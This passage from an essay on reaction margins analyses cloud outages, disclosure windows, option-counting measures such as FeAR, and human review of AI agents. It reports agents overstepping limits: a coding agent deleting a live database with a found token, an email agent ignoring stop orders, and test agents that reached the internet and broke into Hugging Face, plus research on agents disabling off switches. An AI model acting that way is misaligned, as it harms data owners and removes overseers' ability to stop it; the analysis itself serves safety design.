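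The policy that triggered the fault arrived two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control began crashing and restarting worldwide. Google had released the code in stages, but the policy data reached every region at once. A longer observation period wouldn't have helped unless someone had tested the code with such a policy.

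According to Google's report, which the booking-software firm Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google's engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. The new code had an off switch, which was ready to use after about 25 minutes and had reached all regions within 40.

Most regions then started to recover, but one of the largest took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. As the copies of Service Control there restarted, they all requested data from the same database and overloaded it, so engineers had to limit how many could start at a time. A repair can therefore need staging as much as the original change, and the rollback time in the formula above may grow with the number of machines to be rolled back.

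Customers learned about the outage late. GitLab's *Incident Review* records that the company, which hosts software projects, got its first alerts at 18:06 UTC, about 20 minutes after the faulty policy arrived. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, and it failed too.

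Google promised to spread such data gradually enough to detect problems. It also said it would keep new code in critical programs switched off until engineers turn it on, and let requests through if a check in Service Control breaks down. Letting requests through seems right for a quota, since the worst result is that someone uses too much for a while, but it would be a dangerous default for a check on who may read a file.

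### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

On 18 November 2025, a mistake in a file took down much of Cloudflare's network. The file helps Cloudflare recognise automated visitors, and a database query rebuilds it every five minutes. After a change to the database's permissions, the query started listing items twice. The file, which normally has about 60 entries, grew past the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed.

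Cloudflare (2025) dates the first customer errors to 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected them at 11:31. But the engineers only became confident that the file was the cause at about 13:37, and they had a working version in place at 14:30. Detection took three minutes of an outage that lasted about three hours, and the engineers spent most of the rest working out what was wrong.

Cloudflare was updating the database one part at a time, which made the failure harder to diagnose. Every five minutes, the query could produce a good file or a bad one, depending on which part it ran on. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. The company's status page, which ran on another company's servers, also went down by coincidence. Staging the database change gave little protection because each new file still went to every machine at once.

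The second outage came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. To detect attacks, its firewall had to examine a larger part of each request. Engineers were rolling this change out gradually when they noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support it. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off, using a system that sends settings everywhere within seconds.

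Turning it off triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers sent the setting at 08:47, it reached the whole network by 08:48, and the alarm came at 08:50. They reversed it at 09:11, and service returned a minute later. For 25 minutes, the websites of customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles showed errors.

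The engineers had followed the normal procedure for Cloudflare's "killswitch", which disables faulty rules quickly, but nobody had used it on this type of rule before. Using an emergency control also changes the system, so the control needs testing on everything it might have to stop.

A staged rollout would have needed an automatic stop to limit this outage. With five minutes between steps, the alarm would have come two minutes before the second step. But the engineers took 21 minutes from the alarm to the reversal, so a person deciding whether to stop the rollout would have had a negative margin. Software that stopped the rollout at the alarm would have limited the outage to about 0.3 per cent of traffic, assuming the first 1 per cent of servers handled a typical mix.

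Cloudflare has since built such a system (Cloudflare, 2026). The company now releases most settings in steps, monitors each step and automatically reverses a faulty one. If a server receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the last one that worked. During both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems had blocked staff from tools they needed, so the company also prepared backup ways for engineers to reach 18 important internal services. In April 2026, more than 200 people practised using these backups.

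For some services, Cloudflare sends changes to free customers first. Problems on their sites can alert Cloudflare to a bad change before it reaches everyone else, but these customers have almost no margin themselves. That may be fair, since they don't pay for the service, but a small charity's website can matter a lot to the people who rely on it.

The safety work itself caused an outage in February 2026. Cloudflare was replacing a risky manual task with an automated one, and the new automation contained a fault (Cloudflare, 2026). Anyone introducing staged rollouts probably has to introduce them in stages too.

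### An agent that deleted a company's data

In April 2026, a coding agent running in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

The agent deleted a database without being told to. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, writes that it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. It used an access token, a kind of digital key, that it had found on a developer's machine. The token gave access to the whole account, and Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

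The token allowed the action, but the owner had never authorised it. A token with narrower permissions would have stopped the agent, as would a checkpoint where it had to wait for a person's approval.

Railway stored the backups in the same place as the data and deleted both together. The most recent other copy was three months old.

Railway already had a safeguard that would have worked. It kept data deleted through its website for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind. But this *deletion hold* didn't apply to requests from programs, including software agents that could make mistakes in seconds. Another customer had lost data the same way earlier that month, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

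PocketOS's founder alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour hold would have left nearly 48 hours to react. Without the hold, the founder was still waiting for his data more than 30 hours after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway eventually recovered the data, but customers could hardly have counted on that. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the hold now also covers requests from programs.

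A 48-hour hold is short for data that people rarely use. If an agent deletes an archive at 18:00 on Friday and nobody looks for it until 09:00 on Monday, the hold will have ended 15 hours earlier. Roboflow, a company that helps customers build image-recognition models, keeps deleted projects for 30 days, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, but users can remove them immediately by emptying the trash. An agent that can also empty the trash can remove the margin in one more step, so permission to empty the trash should be separate from permission to delete.

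Longer holds use more storage, and a company that has promised to erase someone's personal data can't keep it indefinitely. Both problems seem small compared with losing a live database.

### Notice periods for software flaws

Publishing the details of a software flaw can also leave others too little time to react. People who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and publish later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If they do, the team generally waits 30 days after the release before publishing, so that users can install the fix. When attackers are already using the flaw, makers get 7 days instead of 90.

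The software's maker and its users have separate margins. The maker needs time to understand the flaw, write a fix and test it. Users can do little until the fix appears, and from then on attackers can compare the old and new versions to find out what changed. Suppose attackers need three days to build an attack this way and a hospital installs updates every two weeks. In the worst case, the hospital installs the fix 11 days after the attack is ready, a margin of −11 days, even if the maker met every deadline.

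AI makes patching harder to keep up with because it speeds up finding flaws before it speeds up fixing them. Suppose a small team can fix ten flaws a month. It can handle 30 reports within a 90-day window, but if an AI system sends it 100 at once, 70 will miss the deadline. A longer window for every flaw would help the team, but other people's AI systems may find the same flaws in the meantime. One finder's promise to wait 90 days doesn't bind anyone else, so the time to fix a flaw safely ends when an attacker first exploits it.

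People are also needed to check the reports. A cryptographer's post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that an attack that fully breaks a system is easy to verify, because anyone can run it. Subtler results can come with computer-checked proofs, but experts often still need to check that the proof establishes the right statement.

In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. The companies call this period the "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some signatories sell the models that are closing this window, so they have some control over how long it lasts.

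### Giving defenders access first

One way to lengthen the window is to give a capable model to defenders before anyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Under Project Glasswing, only selected organisations could use the model, to find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June, about two months later, the company released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

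How much time this gained depends on how soon attackers could get something similar elsewhere. Epoch AI judged that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). If other developers kept to the trend, they would have caught up around November.

Epoch found the practical improvement in *finding* flaws less clear. This somewhat weakens the case for the head start, because defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers need to exploit them. But a working attack can also show defenders which of many reports to deal with first.

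Organisations outside the programme gained time only indirectly, by installing fixes from their suppliers. A small water company with old equipment and no full-time security staff may have gained no time.

OpenAI announced a similar approach in September. It planned to release its Astra model broadly but initially limit the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

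### Withholding the method

The decision whether to publish a finding should depend on whether anyone needs time to react to it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither attack affected any system in use, so nobody had to fix anything before the company published.

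Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind cryptography now used to protect the internet. Both made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public.

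A 90-day window would make little sense here, because no single maker can release a fix. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them, and the recommended replacements are the new "post-quantum" standards, which don't have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to take several more years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. That schedule is demanding even for two rich companies that know exactly what the problem is, so a bank with thousands of cash machines will probably need longer.

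Withholding the methods was therefore clearly better than publishing them, which would have left almost everyone with a negative margin. But the announcement still has drawbacks. Attackers now know there is something to find, and two companies finding it separately suggests that a third could too. Defenders can't tell which of their systems to replace first, because the statement doesn't name the algorithms. The US government was also the first to know, and its National Security Agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American networks.

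It may already be too late to protect some data. If the weaknesses affect encryption, anyone who discovers the attack could read encrypted messages they recorded years ago. Switching to new standards protects only messages sent afterwards.

### When slow is dangerous

A slow release also leaves people exposed to attack if the change is a security fix. The React flaw behind Cloudflare's December change let attackers run their own programs on a server without logging in. TechInformed notes that the React team gave it the maximum severity score of 10. Attackers were already using it, according to Verma (2025) in *Cloudflare Outage Linked to Emergency Patch for New React Vulnerability*, and could break into unprotected servers during any time spent observing the change.

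The million-machine example shows the size of the trade-off. With steps of 1, 10 and 100 per cent, 990,000 machines wait for half an hour and 900,000 wait for another half-hour. Compared with an immediate release, that adds 945,000 machine-hours without protection. An immediate release is better when

extra hours exposed × break-ins per hour × cost of a break-in

is greater than

chance of a faulty update × extra hours of outage × cost per hour of outage

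Suppose attackers break into one in every 100,000 unprotected machines each hour, so staging leads to about nine extra break-ins. Suppose also that one update in a thousand crashes every machine. If engineers can undo the crash in 35 minutes, releasing the update immediately adds about 580 machine-hours of outage on average. Immediate release is then better if a break-in does more harm than about 60 hours of downtime on one machine, which it usually would.

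The answer changes if nobody is exploiting the flaw yet. If break-ins are a hundred times rarer, each would have to do as much harm as 6,100 hours of downtime to justify rushing. The answer also changes if the machines need repair by hand, as they did after the CrowdStrike update. If each machine is down for three days, the break-even point is about 7,500 hours, even during attacks.

These averages probably understate the harm of an outage that hits everyone at once. If one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can take patients to another, unless its computers have failed too.

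Operators rarely know the numbers well enough to rely on such a calculation. They can still ask whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can undo a bad fix remotely, and how quickly they would notice one. When the first two answers are yes, it makes sense to deploy the fix quickly.

Operators can also release a fix faster and still stage it. If monitoring detects a crash within three minutes and stops the rollout automatically, the observation periods can shrink from 30 minutes to 5. The fix then reaches everyone after ten minutes, and the extra exposure falls to a sixth. The shorter periods would catch a fault that crashes machines immediately, like those at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, but not one that takes an hour to appear. Operators can sometimes also block the known form of an attack at the firewall, which gives them time to release the proper fix more carefully.

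Many companies keep a separate emergency route for urgent changes, but staff may start using it for everything. In December 2025, Cloudflare was staging a change that protected customers. The change that took their websites down was not staged, though it only turned off a testing tool and could easily have waited. A company could require anyone using the emergency route to state what harm would come from waiting one observation period. An AI agent that releases software should have to do the same, and a person should check its answer before it can skip a step.

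## Margins written as options left open to others

Time to react is only useful if the affected party can do something with it.

Suppose a delivery robot rolls off the kerb and stops in the path of a cyclist riding at 6 metres per second. The cyclist will reach it in 4 seconds, must start braking within 3 seconds to stop in time, and needs 1.5 seconds to respond, so the reaction margin is a comfortable 1.5 seconds. But a car is overtaking on the right, so braking is the only safe move. If the brakes fail, or a van is following too closely for the cyclist to brake safely, the 1.5-second margin doesn't help.

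The same is true of longer notice. A month's warning that an online service will close is ample if customers can export their data, but otherwise it only gives them time to prepare for losing the data.

### Counting the safe moves

An affected party's *feasible actions* are the ones still open to it that don't end in a collision or some other stated harm. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, measure how many of these an actor takes away. Their score, *feasible action-space reduction* (FeAR), compares what the actor did with a *baseline action*, meaning what it would be expected to do otherwise:

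FeAR = (feasible actions under the baseline − feasible actions now) / feasible actions under the baseline

In the cyclist example without the overtaking car, the robot's baseline action is to wait on the kerb. The cyclist then has five safe moves: carry on, speed up, brake, move left or move right. Once the robot is in the way, only braking and moving right remain safe. The score is (5 − 2) / 5, or 0.6.

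A score of 1 means the actor has left the other party no safe move, and 0 means it made no difference. A negative score means it gave the other party more safe moves. George and colleagues limit the score to between −1 and 1, so an actor that steps aside and raises someone's safe moves from two to seven gets −1, not −2.5. They also add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

With the car overtaking, the cyclist has four safe moves to begin with and one afterwards, so the robot's score rises to 0.75 although it blocked the same three moves. That seems right, because losing three options matters more to someone who has few.

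George and colleagues tried the formula in a simulated grid, where each agent has 17 possible moves: staying put, or moving one to four cells in any of four directions. In the simplest case, two agents share a lane and the baseline is to stand still. If the agent behind moves a cell closer, the agent ahead has five safe moves instead of six, which gives a score of 0.17. If it backs off a cell, the agent ahead has seven, and the score is −0.17.

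Scores also depend on what third parties do. In a test with three cars at a junction, a car approaching fast from behind scored 0.7 towards the middle car while the third car was crossing in front. When the third car stayed put, the same approach scored only 0.4, because the middle car had other ways out.

These are constructed cases, and George and colleagues judged the scores by whether they matched intuition. The tests show that the formula behaves as intended, but they don't show whether high-scoring actions lead to more crashes.

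### From grid squares to continuous motion

Real road users choose from a continuous range of moves rather than a set of 17. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats an action as an acceleration held constant for a short time. It divides the possible accelerations into patches by strength and direction. A patch is feasible only if every acceleration in it avoids a collision, and the score compares the total area of the feasible patches.

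In the main example, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path. This removes 30 per cent of the pedestrian's options, which scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down to make room, which gives the robot 10 per cent more options and scores −0.1. In another example, someone accelerates towards a person moving ahead of them. This halves the options of the person in front, because they can no longer slow down safely.

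Slowing down can leave another agent fewer options than speeding up. When two agents' paths crossed, the first one scored 0.1 if it slowed, because it stayed in the other's way for longer, and −0.2 if it sped up and cleared the crossing. The score also includes effects that time to collision can't measure. Two agents accelerating past each other on parallel paths were never going to collide, but they scored 0.2 and 0.1 because each made it unsafe for the other to move sideways.

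An agent that chooses its own moves this way has to combine its scores towards everyone nearby. George and colleagues tried this in a scene with eight agents and found that minimising the average score could lead to a very different move from minimising the worst score. Minimising the worst score seems better when each person has something different to lose, for the same reason that it is then better to design for the smallest reaction margin.

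### Several agents at once

Individual scores can miss harm that several agents cause together. Suppose two robots approach a stationary person from opposite sides, and either one alone would hit the person. Moving one robot back to its baseline doesn't restore any of the person's options, so each robot scores zero even though the person has no safe move left.

In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) solve this by moving a whole group back to its baseline at once. In one simulation, a robot crossed a group of seven pedestrians. Its individual scores showed it taking options from three of them, but the group scores showed it contributing to a loss for all seven. They also ran 250 cases in each of three settings with eight agents. Group effects were strongest when all the agents crossed a junction aggressively,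 and weakened as the agents got further apart.

(Their paper also reprints the limiting function for individual scores, apparently with its bounds swapped. Taken literally, it would turn every score into −1. The 2023 version, which limits scores to between −1 and 1, is the one to use.)

Group scores also help when several agents each remove a small share of someone's options. Suppose a pedestrian has ten safe moves and five robots each block a different one. If any one robot backed off, the pedestrian would have six safe moves instead of five, so each robot scores 0.17. A rule that allows each robot a score of up to 0.2 would pass all five, even though together they have halved the pedestrian's options. Similarly, trading agents can together overwhelm a market even if each stays within its own limit.

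### Whose options a measure counts

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, have developed several ways to measure options. They differ mainly in whose options they count.

*Attainable utility preservation* counts the acting agent's own. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, wanted designers who had given an agent the wrong reward to be able to correct it before it did lasting damage. The agent therefore has a set of other goals as well as its task, and pays a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

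penalty = sum over the other goals of |value if it acts − value if it does nothing|

A scaling factor and an adjustable weight then determine how much this counts against the task. The other goals can be random, and five were enough in one test. In five small grid worlds, an agent that planned ahead with this penalty avoided every side effect, including bumping into a person and disabling its own off switch. An ordinary learning agent avoided two of the five.

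The method protects other people only where their options overlap with the agent's. For example, a robot that locks a corridor behind it and keeps the key preserves all its own options while everyone else loses access to the corridor.

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence its own future. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings, which is the most information, in bits, that the agent's choice of actions could carry into those readings. If the effect of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can produce and tell apart, so eight such outcomes give 3 bits.

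Empowerment therefore counts different outcomes, while FeAR counts moves. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect. The agent can choose between only two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If someone blocks the one action with a different effect, the agent's empowerment falls to zero, but FeAR would record a loss of only one move in a hundred.

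A designer can also calculate empowerment for somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated assistants that moved boxes around a grid to help one user, and measures how much a bystander's actions still affected what happened. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one acting at random, the helpful assistants reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on the conditions. The bystander may still get through a door because the assistant opens it, but no longer decides when. A measure based only on which places the bystander can reach would miss that loss.

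*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds other agents' expected future rewards, multiplied by a "caring coefficient", to the acting agent's own. One version, which amounts to a definition of harm, reduces the agent's reward if others' expected future rewards are lower when it finishes than when it started, but doesn't increase it if they are higher.

In one of their tests, two agents need the only key to a factory. With a caring coefficient of zero, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second never finishes and scores −123. With any coefficient between 1/90 and 1, the first agent takes one extra step to return the key, and the second scores −33. Above 1, the first agent lets the second go ahead. A small amount of care therefore prevents most of the harm, at least when one extra step helps the other agent this much.

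However, the agent needs to know what others want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume it has a probability distribution over their possible goals and prospects, but leave open where that would come from. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) avoids the problem by projecting the agent's own rewards onto others, so the agent estimates how well it would do in their place. But a robot that brakes in a tenth of a second would then overestimate how well a pedestrian could do in the pedestrian's situation.

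| Measure | What it counts | What it needs to know about others |
|---|---|---|
| FeAR | The share of another party's safe moves that an action removes | Where they are, what moves they can make and what everyone is expected to do |
| Attainable utility preservation | Changes in the acting agent's own ability to pursue other goals | Nothing |
| Empowerment of the affected party | How many different outcomes that party can bring about | What they can do and what effect it would have |
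| Considerate agents | Others' expected future rewards | What they want and how well they are likely to do |

FeAR seems the best starting point for reaction margins because it directly measures the affected party's options, and a car or robot can estimate most of the metric's inputs from its sensors.

### Showing intent early

None of these measures depends directly on when the affected party finds out what the actor is doing. FeAR assumes perfect information, so a robot that hides its direction until the last moment can score the same as one that makes it obvious.

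In 2013, the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished *legible motion* from predictable motion. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect, while legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. If two cups stand side by side, the predictable way to reach for the right-hand one is straight toward it, but for much of the way this looks like reaching for either. A legible reach swings out to the right at the start. Their formula for legibility takes the probability an observer would assign to the true goal at each point in the movement and averages it, giving more weight to the early part.

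Legible motion can give others more time to react without making the actor slower. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian approach each other in a corridor at a combined 2 metres per second, and the pedestrian needs 2 seconds to see which side the robot is taking and step the other way. If the robot stays in the middle until they are 3 metres apart, the pedestrian has 1.5 seconds, a margin of −0.5 seconds. If it moves over at 7 metres, the margin is +1.5 seconds. The shipping rule that a change of course must be "readily apparent" is meant to give other ships this extra time.

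However, Dragan and Srinivasa found that a robot that exaggerates its swing too much can leave people unsure whether it is heading for either target. A wide swing also takes up room, so it can give one person more time to react while leaving another with fewer options.

### Choosing the baseline

FeAR depends heavily on what the actor is expected to do. In the two-agent lane, the same small step forward can count as taking room, making no difference or giving room:

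| Expected move of the agent behind | Safe moves for the agent ahead if it does that | Safe moves after it moves one cell forward | FeAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 6 | 5 | 0.17 |
| One cell forward | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Two cells forward | 4 | 5 | −0.25 |

An agent that follows the baseline always has a FeAR score of zero towards others. If a city's baseline is how people there usually drive, and they usually cut in, then cutting in scores zero no matter how little room it leaves. A limit on FeAR therefore needs to be paired with a minimum number of options that others must have left.

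Inaction can't always serve as the baseline, although it sounds more neutral, because a car on a motorway can't do nothing. Even where inaction is possible, Turner and colleagues found that an agent's behaviour depends on how the baseline is defined. An agent that compared the world with its starting state blocked a pallet that was already on its way to a person, because it treated any change as its own side effect. Another agent compared the world with what would have happened if it had never acted. It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be destroyed.

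Turner and colleagues' solution is to make a new comparison between acting and not acting at each step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion after testing several combinations of baselines and measures. But this method suits a running total better than a limit on each action. If a robot reduces someone's safe moves from ten to five, one at a time, no single step scores more than 0.17.

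A one-step comparison can also miss later harm. Turner and colleagues describe an agent with two chances to disable its off switch. If it uses the first, the comparison shows little change, because an agent that did nothing could still use the second. The penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actually being switched off would give 250 at their usual settings. Planning several steps ahead fixed the problem.

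### Options that exist only on paper

FeAR counts a safe move even if nobody could find it in time. For example, it would have counted cutting the power to the trim motor as a safe move for the Lion Air pilots, who never did this.

The arrangement of the options matters too. A pedestrian who can safely go anywhere to the left will probably find a way out, but may not if the same number of safe moves are scattered among dangerous ones. The continuous version of FeAR accounts for this slightly, because it excludes any patch that contains an unsafe acceleration.

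Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people take longer to choose when they have more alternatives, so an extra option that is no better than the others may reduce the margin for all of them.

Options also differ in value. FeAR gives equal weight to braking gently and swerving into a ditch, because both avoid a collision. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how badly equal weighting can go wrong with empowerment. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to those goals. With eight choices at each step, including leaving the switches alone, there are 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. The other assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever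 goal they want, but this allows only 13 distinguishable sequences, or 3.7 bits, so empowerment favours the first assistant.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure that avoids this. For each goal a person might have, the measure uses a model of how they actually behave to estimate how likely they would be to achieve it if they tried. Options that people can't find therefore count for little, and options that serve no goal count for nothing. In 1,000 random simulated environments, the situations that ranked highest on empowerment often ranked lower on a score derived from this measure. The correlation between the rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean they were identical, even though these environments contained no useless options to distort empowerment.

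But someone still has to list the goals and decide how much each matters. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that rewards for different agents may be on very different scales. In one example, an agent with a high caring coefficient for a gardener builds an expensive fence around the garden, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

A rough division of responses is probably enough for reaction margins. A designer can exclude responses that would injure the affected party or make them lose more than the actor stands to gain, and treat the rest as equal.

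### The cost of counting

George and colleagues say that the computation needed for the grid version of FeAR grows exponentially with the number of agents, and that the continuous version is also too slow for real-time use. Scoring groups takes even more computation. Scoring every possible group among seven other agents takes about 128 comparisons, and among 20 it takes about a million. Their 2026 method reduces this work somewhat by looking for the smallest groups that take options away and leaving out agents that give room.

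The other measures have similar problems. Yang and colleagues note that calculating exact empowerment is impractical in complex environments, so researchers approximate it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation requires an agent to work out the best way to pursue each of its extra goals. The original method also offers no principled way to choose the penalty's weight for a given safety target, and no guarantee about how often the agent will exceed that target.

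George and colleagues suggest calculating FeAR slowly in advance and training a faster program to approximate it. Another solution is to count fewer options. When a car pulls out ahead, a driver can brake, change lanes or carry on, and a planner may need to check only those. Someone notified of a deletion can cancel it, copy the data first or restore it afterwards.

### Counting only the options people can use in time

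The following way of combining options and time is a synthesis of the measures above, and nobody has tested it. The idea is to give each option its own reaction margin:

1. List the responses that would prevent the harm at an acceptable cost to the affected party.
2. For each response, subtract the time it requires from the time available for it.
3. Remove the responses with a negative margin, allowing for slow responders as well as average ones.
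4. Calculate FeAR from the responses that remain, both now and under the baseline action.
5. Check that enough of them remain, whatever the FeAR score is.

In the cyclist's case without the overtaking car, moving right takes longer to prepare than braking, because the cyclist has to look behind first. It must also start earlier. Suppose these are the times, with and without a light on the robot that flashes one second before it moves:

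| Response | Available time | Required time | Margin | Margin with the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 3 s | 1.5 s | +1.5 s | +2.5 s |
| Move right | 2 s | 2.5 s | −0.5 s | +0.5 s |

Without the light, the cyclist can use only one of the two remaining moves. If all five moves were usable under the baseline, the score is 0.8. The light lowers it to 0.6 by making the second move usable, although the robot takes up just as much room.

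A reasonable minimum would be two usable responses that don't fail for the same reason. Braking gently and braking hard, for example, both fail if the brake cable breaks. One response may be enough if it is extremely reliable.

The same check works for the storage agent in the first section. At ten minutes' notice, cancelling the deletion wasn't a usable response, but restoring the snapshots would have been if they had stayed recoverable. With an hour's notice, cancelling would have been usable too. A scheduler fault that blocked the cancellation wouldn't prevent restoring the snapshots, but both responses would fail if the only person who would notice the deletion were on leave for a fortnight.

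## AI agents and the people who review them

A person who reviews an AI agent's work is also an affected party, and how long they have to react depends on what the agent does while they decide. If the agent stops at a *checkpoint* until someone approves the next step, the reviewer can take as long as they need, and a late answer only causes delay. If it announces a step and goes ahead after ten minutes unless someone objects, the reviewer has ten minutes. If it acts first and someone checks later, the reviewer has until the effects become permanent, which for an email to a customer happens as soon as the agent sends it.

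Stopping for approval therefore looks like the safe choice, but it gets expensive when many agents wait for the same person.

### The review queue

Suppose a reviewer can clear 60 items an hour and agents send 40. On average, an item takes 3 minutes from arrival to decision, waiting included. If the agents send 55 an hour, it takes 12 minutes. The formula, in hours, is

average time = 1 / (items the reviewer can clear per hour − items arriving per hour)

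| Items arriving per hour | Average time | Slowest 5 per cent take more than | Share that take over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 min | 9 min | 4% |
| 55 | 12 min | 36 min | 43% |
| 59 | 60 min | 3 hours | 85% |
| 70 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually |

At 55 items an hour, the reviewer is busy 92 per cent of the time. If the agents go ahead after ten minutes unless someone objects, they act on 43 per cent of the items before the reviewer has decided. At 70 an hour, about 80 items are waiting by the end of an eight-hour day, and the next one will wait 80 minutes.

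This is the simplest model in queueing theory. It assumes one reviewer who takes items in order of arrival and never takes a break or changes speed. It also assumes that items arrive at random, independently of one another, and that most reviews are short but a few are long. The averages apply once the queue has run long enough to settle down. Real agents often send work in bursts, which makes waits longer. If 30 agents finish their plans at the same moment, the last plan waits about half an hour even if nothing else arrives.

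The least realistic assumption is that reviewers work at a constant speed. A reviewer who falls behind can read less of each item. At 30 seconds an item, the reviewer with 55 arrivals an hour would clear each one less than a minute after it arrived, on average. The queue would almost disappear, so a short queue is weak evidence that reviewers have enough time.

Adding a second reviewer to the same queue works better. At 55 items an hour, it cuts the average time from 12 minutes to about 1.3. Sending a single reviewer only 40 of the 55 items cuts it to 3 minutes, provided someone can tell which 15 don't need a person.

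### An inbox and a stop order that didn't work

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, let an agent loose on her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act through a person's own computer and accounts. Her posts on X describe what happened:

1. She told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.
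2. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to fit the model's memory, and her instruction got lost.
3. The agent started deleting emails in bulk.
4. She told it to stop, in messages from her phone, but it carried on.
5. She ran to the computer that it was running on and stopped it there.

The agent broke an instruction, so its deletions weren't nominally permitted. The case is more useful as an example of a failed stop channel, the route by which an order to stop reaches the agent. Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do while there were still emails to save. But her messages had no effect, so her required time grew by however long it took her to reach the computer. An agent that deletes two emails a second will delete ten if a stop order takes five seconds to work, and 240 if the user has to run for two minutes to reach the computer.

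The model has to interpret a stop order sent as a chat message, and it may not read the message until it finishes what it is doing. A button that cuts off the agent's access to the mailbox works regardless of what the model does. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, make the same argument about permissions. They don't count an instruction such as "do not delete files" as a security control, because a model may fail to follow it. An agent that only summarises emails should have no way of deleting them. Yue's approval rule would also have stayed in force if the email software had enforced it.

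### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted much longer, and people had several earlier chances to stop the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report give these dates:

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team noticed |
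| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to a security test and decided not to stop the test |
| 4 to 7 July | Caused an outage | Staff made repairs and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet | |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's research network | OpenAI investigated a new alert and began stopping the tests |
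| 20 July | | OpenAI linked the two cases, told Hugging Face and started containing the agents |

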